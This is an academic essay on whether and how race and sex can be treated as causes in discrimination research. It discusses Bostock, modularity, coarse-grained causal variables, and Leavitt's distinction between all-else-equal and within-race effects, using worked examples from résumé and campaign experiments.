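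Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, criticised the test shortly before the decision. They wanted the employees to win, and two of them had filed a brief on the employees' side. Their complaint was that "one thing" is ambiguous. Suppose an employer fires a man for marrying a man. His lawyers and the employer's lawyers can both imagine him as a woman:

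| What stays the same | The woman he becomes | What the employer does | Is sex a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sex of the spouse | A woman married to a man | Keeps her | Yes |
| Being in a same-sex marriage | A woman married to a woman | Fires her | No |

To state the problem in Pearl's terms, let A be the employee's sex, P the spouse's sex, and G whether the two are the same. The employer fires people when G = 1. A graph with A and P has an arrow from A to the firing, because A matters when P is fixed. A graph with A and G has no such arrow, because the firing depends on G alone. Both graphs correctly predict whether this employer will fire each employee. No modular model can include all three variables, because any two determine the third by definition, so changing A while holding both P and G fixed is contradictory. Modularity fails because of how the variables are defined,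 not because of biology or the limits of surgery.

Dembroff and colleagues conclude that the test's results reflect what its user already believed about which practices are wrong. They point out that conservatives prefer the narrow comparison when the subject is affirmative action and the broad one when it is sexual orientation. They propose looking for a social explanation instead. When Beyoncé sings in "If I Were a Boy" that she wouldn't be questioned about her companions, the explanation is what people expect of boys, not male anatomy. Similarly, an employer who fires a man for marrying a man does so because the man has defied what people expect of men. Dembroff and colleagues add that this explains the firing, but that showing it to be wrongful also takes a moral theory. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann later applied the criticism to the *Bostock* majority in *Supreme Confusion About Causality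 at the Supreme Court*.

Others criticize the ruling from the opposite direction. According to the blog post *Bostock and textualism* (2023), Mitchell Berman and Guha Krishnamurthi argue that such an employer acts on the employee's sexual orientation and not on sex, so the Court misunderstood causation. The post replies that English just happens to have a separate word for men who love men and women who love women, and that the existence of a word can't take those people out of the statute's protection. It adds that treating gay men and lesbians equally badly doesn't help the employer, because two acts of discrimination don't cancel out.

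The reply's reason for preferring the graph with A and P concerns the statute's purpose. The algebra is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to prefer either graph. The test can still be useful in some cases. The pension plan in *Manhart* charged women more than men because women live longer on average. The rule referred to sex itself, so a woman would have paid less as a man, whichever of her other traits we hold fixed. The problem arises when an employer's rule combines sex with something else.

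### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues accept that other features make up race, but deny that this rules out causal models of it. In their example, a crimson card is red, but being crimson doesn't cause it to be red, and nobody can make a card crimson without making it red. A graph with both "red" and "crimson" in it would therefore violate modularity. Redness can still have effects, but the two variables belong in separate models, one coarser than the other.

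Suppose a pigeon pecks at some cards and ignores others. A fine-grained model has a variable for the card's exact shade, and a coarse one has a variable only for whether the card is red. An alignment maps each shade to red or not red, so that crimson and scarlet count as red while navy and olive do not. The coarse model is acceptable if it satisfies causal consistency, meaning that an intervention on the shade and the corresponding intervention on the colour lead to the same result. If the pigeon pecks at every shade of red, setting the card to crimson or scarlet gives the result the coarse model predicts for do(red). If it pecks only at crimson, do(red) has no single result and "red" is the wrong variable. Causal consistency is close to the SUTVA condition that a treatment has only one version.

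They apply the same idea to résumé studies, with race as the coarse variable and the features on the page as the fine ones. Here is an invented study with two such features, a name and an address:

| Callback rate | Address in a mostly white suburb | Address in a mostly Black neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 10% | 8% |
| Lakisha | 7% | 5% |

If an applicant's name alone determines their race and the model leaves out addresses, causal consistency fails, because do(race = Black) gives 7% or 5% depending on the address. The researcher can fix this by making address a separate variable, and the effect of being Black is then −3 points at either address. Alternatively, she can count address as part of race, so that "white" means Emily in the suburb and "Black" means Lakisha in the other neighbourhood. The effect is then −5 points. This alignment has the drawback of assigning no race to the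 mixed applications, but it is also causally consistent for the cases it covers.

The critics therefore can't conclude that race isn't modular just because it has parts. Their mistake was to draw an arrow from race to one of its own parts. Once the analyst treats the address as part of race, the coarse model no longer includes it as a separate variable, and what remains can be modular.

Consistency rules out some alignments, but it doesn't settle whether to use −3 or −5. A constructivist who thinks that segregated neighbourhoods are part of what race is in America will choose −5, and someone who thinks employers may prefer applicants who live nearby will choose −3. If an analyst counted every difference that history has produced as part of race, there would be nothing left to hold equal when comparing people, and the "effect of race" would be the whole raw gap. An alignment also describes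 one society at one time. If neighbourhoods became mixed, an address would stop being a sign of race, and the analyst would need a new alignment. So the framework works well for individual applicants but leaves the problem Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised about large social changes largely unsolved.

Mossé and colleagues also distinguish discrimination against someone for having an attribute from discrimination against someone for breaking the norms associated with it. This distinction helps with *Bostock*, where the employer had hired many men and objected only to those who broke its norms for men.

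Some constructionists think their view makes race easier to vary. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that on a broad range of constructionist views, a person's race can be manipulated, so counterfactuals about it make sense without relying on outdated biology. This is plausible if a person's race depends on how others classify her, because they could have classified her differently. It is less plausible if race also depends on ancestry and family history, because changing those would mean giving her a different family.

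### Woodward's alternative

James Woodward, the philosopher who earlier found several possible experiments behind "being female causes discrimination", accepts much of the critics' case in *Race as a Cause* (2026). He thinks that when nobody can say how to manipulate a property, claims about its effects are usually unclear and need rewording. The claim that race causes low income commits us to counterfactuals we don't know how to assess. He adds that such claims are associated with failures of modularity, and that the relationships they describe are not "autonomous", an econometric term for relationships that would still hold if other parts of the economy changed.

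But he still regards causal analysis as central to dealing with racial inequality. He wants researchers to study the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage people by race. For example, a researcher could ask how much a bank's rule against lending in certain districts lowered the wealth of Black families, instead of asking how much race lowered it. Holland could accept such a rule as a treatment, just as he could accept patrol routes. Woodward takes the same view of discrimination and rejects Marcellesi's claim that we have to treat race as a cause to make sense of it.

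This position seems the most useful for anyone choosing a policy, and it turns the critics' strongest point into a research method. If race consists partly of practices such as biased lending, each practice is a possible cause in its own right. But mechanisms can also fail to be modular, since a bank barred from refusing loans in certain districts may start refusing them to people in certain occupations. The researcher also has to say which mechanisms count as racialised. The lending rule may never mention race, but history and the people it harms connect it to race, and an estimate of its effect on wealth won't show that connection.

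### Withholding judgement

Tolbert recommends agnosticism about the effects of race. This is a claim about evidence, not about what race is. It is reasonable to withhold judgement about the effects of a supposed cause when many unmeasured factors confound it, and Tolbert argues that this is always true of race. Tolbert uses "confounding" broadly, to cover two different problems.

One problem is a lack of overlap, as in a segregated city where hardly any white children live in the poorest districts. In the antebellum South, no enslaved person held a privileged position that could be compared with a white person's. This creates a dilemma for the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who holds that societies form races by ranking groups. The more thoroughly a society does so, the less overlap there is, and the harder it is to learn what effects race has. Tolbert concludes that reparations would have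 a scientific benefit as well as a moral one, because a more equal society would be easier to study.

The other problem is that racial categories are ambiguous, as total cholesterol is. Total cholesterol includes one type that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it, so the effect of setting the total to 200 depends on the mixture. "Black" likewise covers, among others, recent Nigerian immigrants, many of them highly educated, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States. Tolbert thinks that if race is a cluster of elements, as Sen and Wasow hold, we may be able to learn the effects of the elements while suspending judgement about the whole.

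Tolbert considers the objection that wealth comes after race, so an analyst should not adjust for it and doesn't need the overlap. Tolbert replies that causation runs both ways, because a group's poverty helps to make it a race. That may be true of groups, but it doesn't follow that an individual's salary affects that individual's race. Kohler-Hausmann does cite some evidence of a loop for individuals, from research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner in which other people became more likely to classify someone as white after that person succeeded. Even so, an analyst can separate the variables by time. How others classify a woman at 20 may affect her income at 30, which may affect how they classify her at 40. An analyst studying the effect of her classification at 20 still has no reason to hold her income at 30 fixed.

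*Does Race have Confounders?* (Loux and Wankum, 2026) shows that treating common covariates as confounders when they are not can bias an estimate of a racial effect. This result weakens Tolbert's premise that race always has many confounders, although a family's wealth before a child is born is still a strong candidate. The ambiguity argument holds up better but, like Daniel and colleagues' version, it supports doubt about the size of race's effect more than doubt about whether race has one, just as people don't doubt that cholesterol affects heart disease because of the cholesterol example.

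### Does morality enter the model itself?

All of these writers allow for moral judgement, but they differ mainly over where it enters. Kohler-Hausmann makes it part of the definition of discrimination, so no causal estimate could replace it. In the framework of Mossé and colleagues, it informs the choice of alignment, where opponents can see and challenge it. Woodward's account of mechanisms relies on it least, because a lending rule has the same effect on wealth whatever one thinks of the rule. Calling the rule unjust still takes a further argument.

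Lily Hu thinks morality plays a larger role in causal modelling than this. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World objects that path-specific diagrams combine claims about how society works with judgements about which effects are fair. Hu's *Normative Facts and Causal Structure* makes the bolder claim that facts about what is right or fair can bear on causal structure itself.

In the case of the man whose employer fired him for marrying a man, a moral view may well decide whether we describe him by his spouse's sex or by his orientation, and so whether our graph has an arrow from sex to the firing. But once we have chosen the variables, moral views have no further influence on the arrows, and both sides' lawyers would agree about what each graph predicts. It seems better to say that both graphs are true and that morality, or the purpose of the statute, decides which one matters. A court still has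 to choose between them, because it must give one verdict and the two graphs support different ones.

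## Must an effect of race hold everything else equal?

Researchers who swap names on CVs and the constructivists who criticise them seem to agree that a causal comparison has to hold everything else fixed. Sen and Wasow therefore study one racial cue at a time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that such a comparison removes much of what race is, so its result can't be an effect of race. Leavitt rejects the shared assumption in *Which Effect of Race?*, arguing that a contrast in which other traits change along with race can be just as causal as one in which they stay the same.

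Leavitt introduces the problem with a study of religion. In 2010 Claire Adida and colleagues tested whether French employers discriminate against Muslims. They changed only the religion signalled on a Senegalese applicant's CV and found that fewer employers would respond positively to the Muslim. But public debate in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin, whom people compare with Christians of European origin. Senegalese Muslims and Senegalese Christians are both unusual cases in that debate. Because the study isolates religion from origin and language, it doesn't measure how employers treat the people the debate is mostly about.

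### Four kinds of file

Like Greiner and Rubin, Leavitt studies effects on the decision-maker. Each file an employer might read has its own potential outcome, and the difference between her responses to any two files is a causal effect on her. If one file belongs to a Black applicant and the other to a white applicant, Leavitt counts the difference in her responses as an effect of race, even if the files differ in other ways.

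This works only if a file can combine either race with any other features. Leavitt argues that it can, because race depends on actual or presumed descent, while traits such as neighbourhood are only more or less typical of a race's members. A white man arrested in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood is an unusual case, but he is still white.

We can read the table for the invented firm in this way, with sex in place of race, as the firm's average response to four kinds of file. If R(a, m) is the hiring rate of files with sex a (1 for women) and degree status m, then R(0, 1) = 0.5, R(0, 0) = 0.2, R(1, 1) = 0.3 and R(1, 0) = 0.1.

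The all-else-equal effect compares files with the same degree status, then averages the differences using one set of weights w(m) for both sexes:

all-else-equal effect = the sum over m of { R(1, m) − R(0, m) } × w(m)

With weights from all applicants, this is −0.145, the gap that adjusting for the degree gave earlier.

The within-race effect (here, within-sex) gives each group its own weights. Write p₁(m) for the share of women with degree status m, and p₀(m) for the share of men:

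within-race effect = the sum over m of R(1, m) × p₁(m) − the sum over m of R(0, m) × p₀(m)

With the actual share of degree holders in each group, this is −0.22, the firm's raw gap. The two effects would be equal if men and women had degrees at the same rate, or if the firm ignored degrees.

The −0.22 equals the total effect in the structural model, but it measures something different. The total effect concerns what applicants would have become if their sex had been different, including whether they would have earned a degree. The within-race effect takes the usual mix of women's files and the usual mix of men's as given, and measures how the firm responds to them.

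For the firm that hires only on polish, the total effect of race is either zero or −0.09, depending on whether family wealth counts as an effect of race. The within-race effect is −0.09 in both cases, because the firm reads the same files whatever the source of the applicants' family wealth.

### What random assignment has to do

The within-race effect can differ from the raw gap. The two coincide at the invented firm because a single employer judges everyone. Suppose that one recruiter accepts 40% of all files and another accepts 10%, whatever the files contain. If 80% of men's files and 20% of women's files go to the first recruiter, the recruiters accept 34% of men's files and 16% of women's. The raw gap is 18 points, but the all-else-equal and within-race effects are both zero because neither recruiter's decisions depend on sex.

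An experimenter avoids this by giving every recruiter the same chance of receiving each kind of file. Leavitt calls this assignment unit-blind and proves that it is enough to estimate either effect without bias, as long as each kind of file with a positive weight goes to some recruiters. Most experimenters also make sex independent of the rest of the file, so that a CV with a degree is as likely to carry a woman's name as a man's. Leavitt calls this profile-blindness and shows that it only makes the simple difference between women's files and men's files an all-else-equal effect, and does nothing to remove bias.

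Suppose a researcher sends the firm 100 files of each of the four kinds. The four average responses are enough to calculate both −0.145 and −0.22, using different weights for each. Leavitt thinks researchers have overlooked this because they use "confounding" for two separate things, a link between recruiters and the files they get, and a link between race and other traits. Removing the second link is a choice about which question to ask, although it looks like good method.

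Researchers seldom explain that choice. Many political scientists run conjoint experiments, which describe imaginary people using randomly combined attributes. In a review that Leavitt cites, 88% of articles on such experiments made all values of each attribute equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their probabilities in the main text.

A single set of weights also works badly when the groups have little in common. In one of Leavitt's invented examples, 60% of Black arrestees come from a disadvantaged neighbourhood and have a long criminal record, while 5% have neither feature. For white arrestees these percentages are reversed. The only files common in both groups are those with just one of the two features, which make up 35% of each group. Comparing only those files ignores most people of both races, but including the rest means giving weight to files that are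 rare in one of the groups.

### Do Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate?

Leavitt applies both effects to a campaign experiment in *Se Habla Español* (Zárate, Quezada-Llanes and Armenta 2023). In the experiment, 503 Hispanic Americans heard a short speech by a fictional state representative. A written introduction called him either Josh Martin, who was white, or Josué Martínez, who was Latino. The speech was entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, in either an American or a native accent. One actor made all three recordings, which were the same for both candidates. Respondents then said whether they would vote for the candidate, trust him, like him and feel represented by him. Their answers formed a score from 0 to 1.

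| Average score | English only | Spanish, American accent | Spanish, native accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Martin | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Josué Martínez | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Zárate and colleagues compared the candidates separately for each language version. They found a preference for the Hispanic candidate when he spoke only English, but not in either Spanish version.

Leavitt excludes the English version and weights the two Spanish versions by how often real candidates speak with each accent. Among candidates for the US House of Representatives who spoke Spanish in advertisements between 2010 and 2018, 96% of the Anglos had an American accent and 83% of the Hispanics had a native one. Using each group's own accent shares as weights, the Hispanic candidate averages 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 = 0.60 and the Anglo candidate averages 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.50. The within-race effect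 is 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.15. The all-else-equal effect, which gives the native accent a weight of 52% for both candidates, is −0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.03.

Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward a Hispanic candidate who speaks as Hispanic candidates usually do, and that the standard comparison hides this. The calculation is right, but the 0.10 comes entirely from the accent. Respondents liked Josh Martin just as much when he had a native accent, so voters who cared only about fluent Spanish would have produced the same figure. Leavitt can answer that language is part of what it means to be Hispanic, as much research on Latino politics treats it. Whether the 0.10 is a preference for Hispanic candidates or for good Spanish depends on whether one accepts that view.

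The near-zero figure also depends on leaving out the English version. Giving all three versions equal weight would make the all-else-equal effect about 0.04. Only 40 House candidates used a Spanish-language advertisement in 2018, so weights based on all candidates would fall almost entirely on the English version, where both effects are about 0.12. The two effects therefore differ sharply only for candidates who campaign in Spanish. The size of the within-race effect is also uncertain. In a second study by Zárate and colleagues, with about a thousand Hispanic respondents, a native accent raised scores by 0.044 over English, compared with 0.122 in the first study, so the within-race effect would probably have been smaller in the second.

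### When a name changes several beliefs at once

So far the researcher has chosen what each file contains. If recruiters see only a name, they form their own beliefs about the applicant's race, class and so on. Leavitt defines a separate effect for this case. It covers only compliers, the recruiters who would take the applicant to be Black under one name and white under the other. For each complier, let V(1) be her other beliefs about the applicant under the Black-sounding name, and V(0) her other beliefs under the white-sounding name:

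natural race effect among compliers = the mean over compliers of { Y(1, V(1)) − Y(0, V(0)) }

To estimate it, a researcher divides the name's effect on callbacks by its effect on perceived race, as in the earlier example of Tamika. This assumes that no recruiter takes the names to signal the opposite races and that a name affects callbacks only through the beliefs it produces. It also assumes that a name changes a recruiter's other beliefs only if it changes her view of the applicant's race.

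In that example, being taken for Black lowered her callback rate by 3 percentage points, the belief that she grew up poor lowered it by another point, and 90% of recruiters took her to be Black. If only those recruiters also infer that she was poor, her callback rate falls by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, and dividing by 0.9 gives 4. Researchers who want information equivalence would say that 4 overstates the effect of race, which is 3. Leavitt says that 4 is a valid effect of race for anyone who thinks class is part of what race means to recruiters. If the other 10% of recruiters also infer poverty, the ratio is the 4.1 from before, which is wrong for both purposes.

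The campaign experiment allows this calculation because respondents also reported what race they thought the candidate was. In the English version, the Hispanic name and label raised the share who saw the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points, and the effect among compliers was 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20. Leavitt found no clear effect in the Spanish versions, where the accent also affected whether respondents saw the candidate as Hispanic. When Josh Martin spoke Spanish like a native, 35% of respondents thought he was Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English.

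### Discrimination that is already in the file

Leavitt takes the difference between the groups' files as given. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, ask how much of that difference comes from discrimination by other people. They define direct discrimination as responding differently to identical files. Total discrimination is the difference in average treatment between groups who were equally qualified before a chosen set of decisions, such as a teacher's and then an employer's. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that comes from direct discrimination in the other decisions.

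Suppose biased teachers caused the whole gap in degrees among the invented firm's applicants. If the researcher includes the teachers, total discrimination is 0.22. The systemic part is what women lose by having fewer degrees, which is 0.06 or 0.09 depending on whose hiring rates we use, as with the indirect effects. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two, which gives a systemic part of 0.075 and leaves 0.145 as direct discrimination. If the researcher leaves the teachers out, the systemic part disappears.

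Their first experiment sent applications under invented names to car-industry firms. Among applicants with no work experience, 25.6% of those with distinctively white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. One line of relevant experience raised the rates to 31% and 27%, so the gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to 4. A study that used only experienced applicants would find little discrimination and overlook how hard it is for Black applicants to get that experience.

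To estimate that difficulty, Bohren and colleagues asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to a job offer. The managers' answer was 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. The researchers also counted local openings and found a median of eight. Roughly calculated, an applicant with a white name who applied to eight such jobs would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one, compared with 45% for an applicant with a Black name. Bohren and colleagues conclude that, at the median, measuring only direct discrimination misses nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring. This share is less certain than the callback gaps because it combines about a thousand applications with managers' survey answers, and the study did not follow real careers.

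The second experiment is about recommendation letters. A language model wrote letters for candidates with identical CVs and different first names, and it described men and women differently, much as human referees do. Bohren and colleagues then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates from three sets:

- men's names with letters written for men
- women's names with those same letters, after changing the names and pronouns
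- women's names with letters written for women

Managers rated their likelihood of hiring women with women's letters 28.6% of a standard deviation lower than that of hiring men. Women with men's letters did about as well as men, and 26.6% of a standard deviation better than women with women's letters. An experiment that changed only the name would have found no discrimination here. The result shows that the wording of letters can matter a great deal to managers, but the size of the effect depends on how closely the model's letters resemble real ones.

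Managers who know about earlier discrimination do not necessarily correct for it. In a study reported in an earlier draft of their paper, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers that discrimination had reduced Black applicants' work experience. The managers still rated Black applicants with the reduced experience about 0.2 standard deviations below white applicants, mostly because of the difference in experience.

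### Who decides what to hold fixed?

Bohren and colleagues illustrate the choice with three imaginary economists who study screening for bowel cancer and reach different findings, each correct for the comparison it rests on. A nurse writes down each patient's history, and a doctor reads the notes and decides whether to recommend screening. One economist compares patients with identical notes and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for white patients. Another compares patients who told the nurse the same things and finds a slight disadvantage for Black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large disadvantage for Black patients, who know less about their relatives' illnesses because their families have seen doctors less often.

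Health researchers have an official standard for choosing between such comparisons. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that isn't due to "access-related factors or clinical needs, preferences, and appropriateness of intervention". Thomas McGuire and colleagues applied this in 2006 by holding patients' health fixed and leaving differences in socioeconomic status as they were. Leavitt calls the result a mixed effect, because it is all-else-equal for some features and within-race for others. With h for health and s for income:

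mixed effect = the sum over h of w(h) × { the sum over s of R(1, h, s) × p₁(s | h) − the sum over s of R(0, h, s) × p₀(s | h) }

Here p₁(s | h) is the share of Black patients in health h who have income s, and p₀(s | h) is the corresponding share for white patients.

Suppose a doctor treats 80% of sicker patients who are well off and 50% of those who are poor. For healthier patients, the figures are 40% and 10%. The doctor's decisions don't depend on race. But 60% of Black patients are sicker, compared with 40% of white patients, and at each level of health, 40% of Black patients are poor, compared with 10% of white patients.

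| What the comparison holds fixed | Effect of race on the chance of treatment |
|---|---|
| Health and income | 0 |
| Health only | −0.09 |
| Nothing | −0.01 |

The all-else-equal effect is zero because the doctor ignores race. The within-race effect is almost zero because Black patients are poorer, which lowers their chance of treatment, but also sicker, which raises it. Only the mixed effect shows that Black patients get less care than equally ill white patients, so a hospital that reported either of the other effects instead could miss the problem.

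Under the wording of the standard quoted above, a difference that comes from access to care is not a disparity. The wording in *Race/Ethnicity, insurance, income and access to care*, however, covers differences "in access or treatment". A gap that arises because fewer Black patients have insurance could therefore count as a disparity under the second wording but not the first.

Leavitt suggests a similar division for police use of force, based on the law. Openly carrying a weapon bears on whether force is justified, so the researcher holds it fixed. A person's clothes and neighbourhood are not legal grounds for force, so they can vary with race. If police are rougher with everybody in mostly Black neighbourhoods, that roughness is part of the effect of race in this comparison, but not in an all-else-equal one. Other features, such as resisting arrest, are harder to place. A police union might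 want to hold resistance fixed, while a critic might answer that officers provoke it more often from Black civilians.

Courts also choose what to hold fixed. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, workers challenged a company's rule that they needed a high school diploma to transfer between jobs. The rule applied to Black and white workers alike, but the US Supreme Court found it discriminatory because the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. In Leavitt's terms, the Court held ability fixed and let diplomas vary. Bohren and colleagues point out that a researcher who compared workers with the same education would have found no discrimination.

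### Choosing the weights and the justified part

Leavitt's approach gives researchers a lot of freedom, which they could misuse. At the invented firm, the all-else-equal effect is between −0.20 and −0.10 whatever weights we choose. The within-race effect can be anywhere from −0.40, if no women and all men have the degree, to +0.10, if all women and no men have it. Leavitt also allows weights that favour the most typical members of each group, and a researcher who relied on popular ideas of who is typical could build a stereotype into the estimate.

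Weights taken from a measured population, such as the firm's actual applicants, remove much of this freedom, especially if the researcher fixes them before seeing the results. The researcher still has to choose the population, and in the campaign experiment it mattered whether the population was all candidates or only those who spoke Spanish. Leavitt recommends either reporting several effects side by side, so readers can see how much the choice matters, or defending one of them.

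A harder objection is that a large within-race effect may include justified treatment. If the job at the invented firm requires the degree, part of the −0.22 is a preference for qualified staff. The firm that hires only on polish has a within-race effect of −0.09 even though it never considers race. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether polish matters to the work, which the estimate doesn't measure. The −0.09 is therefore not proof of racial bias, just as a zero all-else-equal effect is not proof of fairness.

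Leavitt accepts that a moral or legal view has to guide the choice of what to hold fixed, but denies that this makes the estimate a moral judgement. Once a researcher has decided to let degrees vary, anyone with the firm's four hiring rates and the share of each sex with the degree will get −0.22, whatever they think of the firm. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply, correctly, that people care about the number only because of what they already believe about race and fairness. But that is a reason to state those beliefs when reporting the number, and Leavitt's definitions make this easier because they require the researcher to say whether each feature is held fixed.
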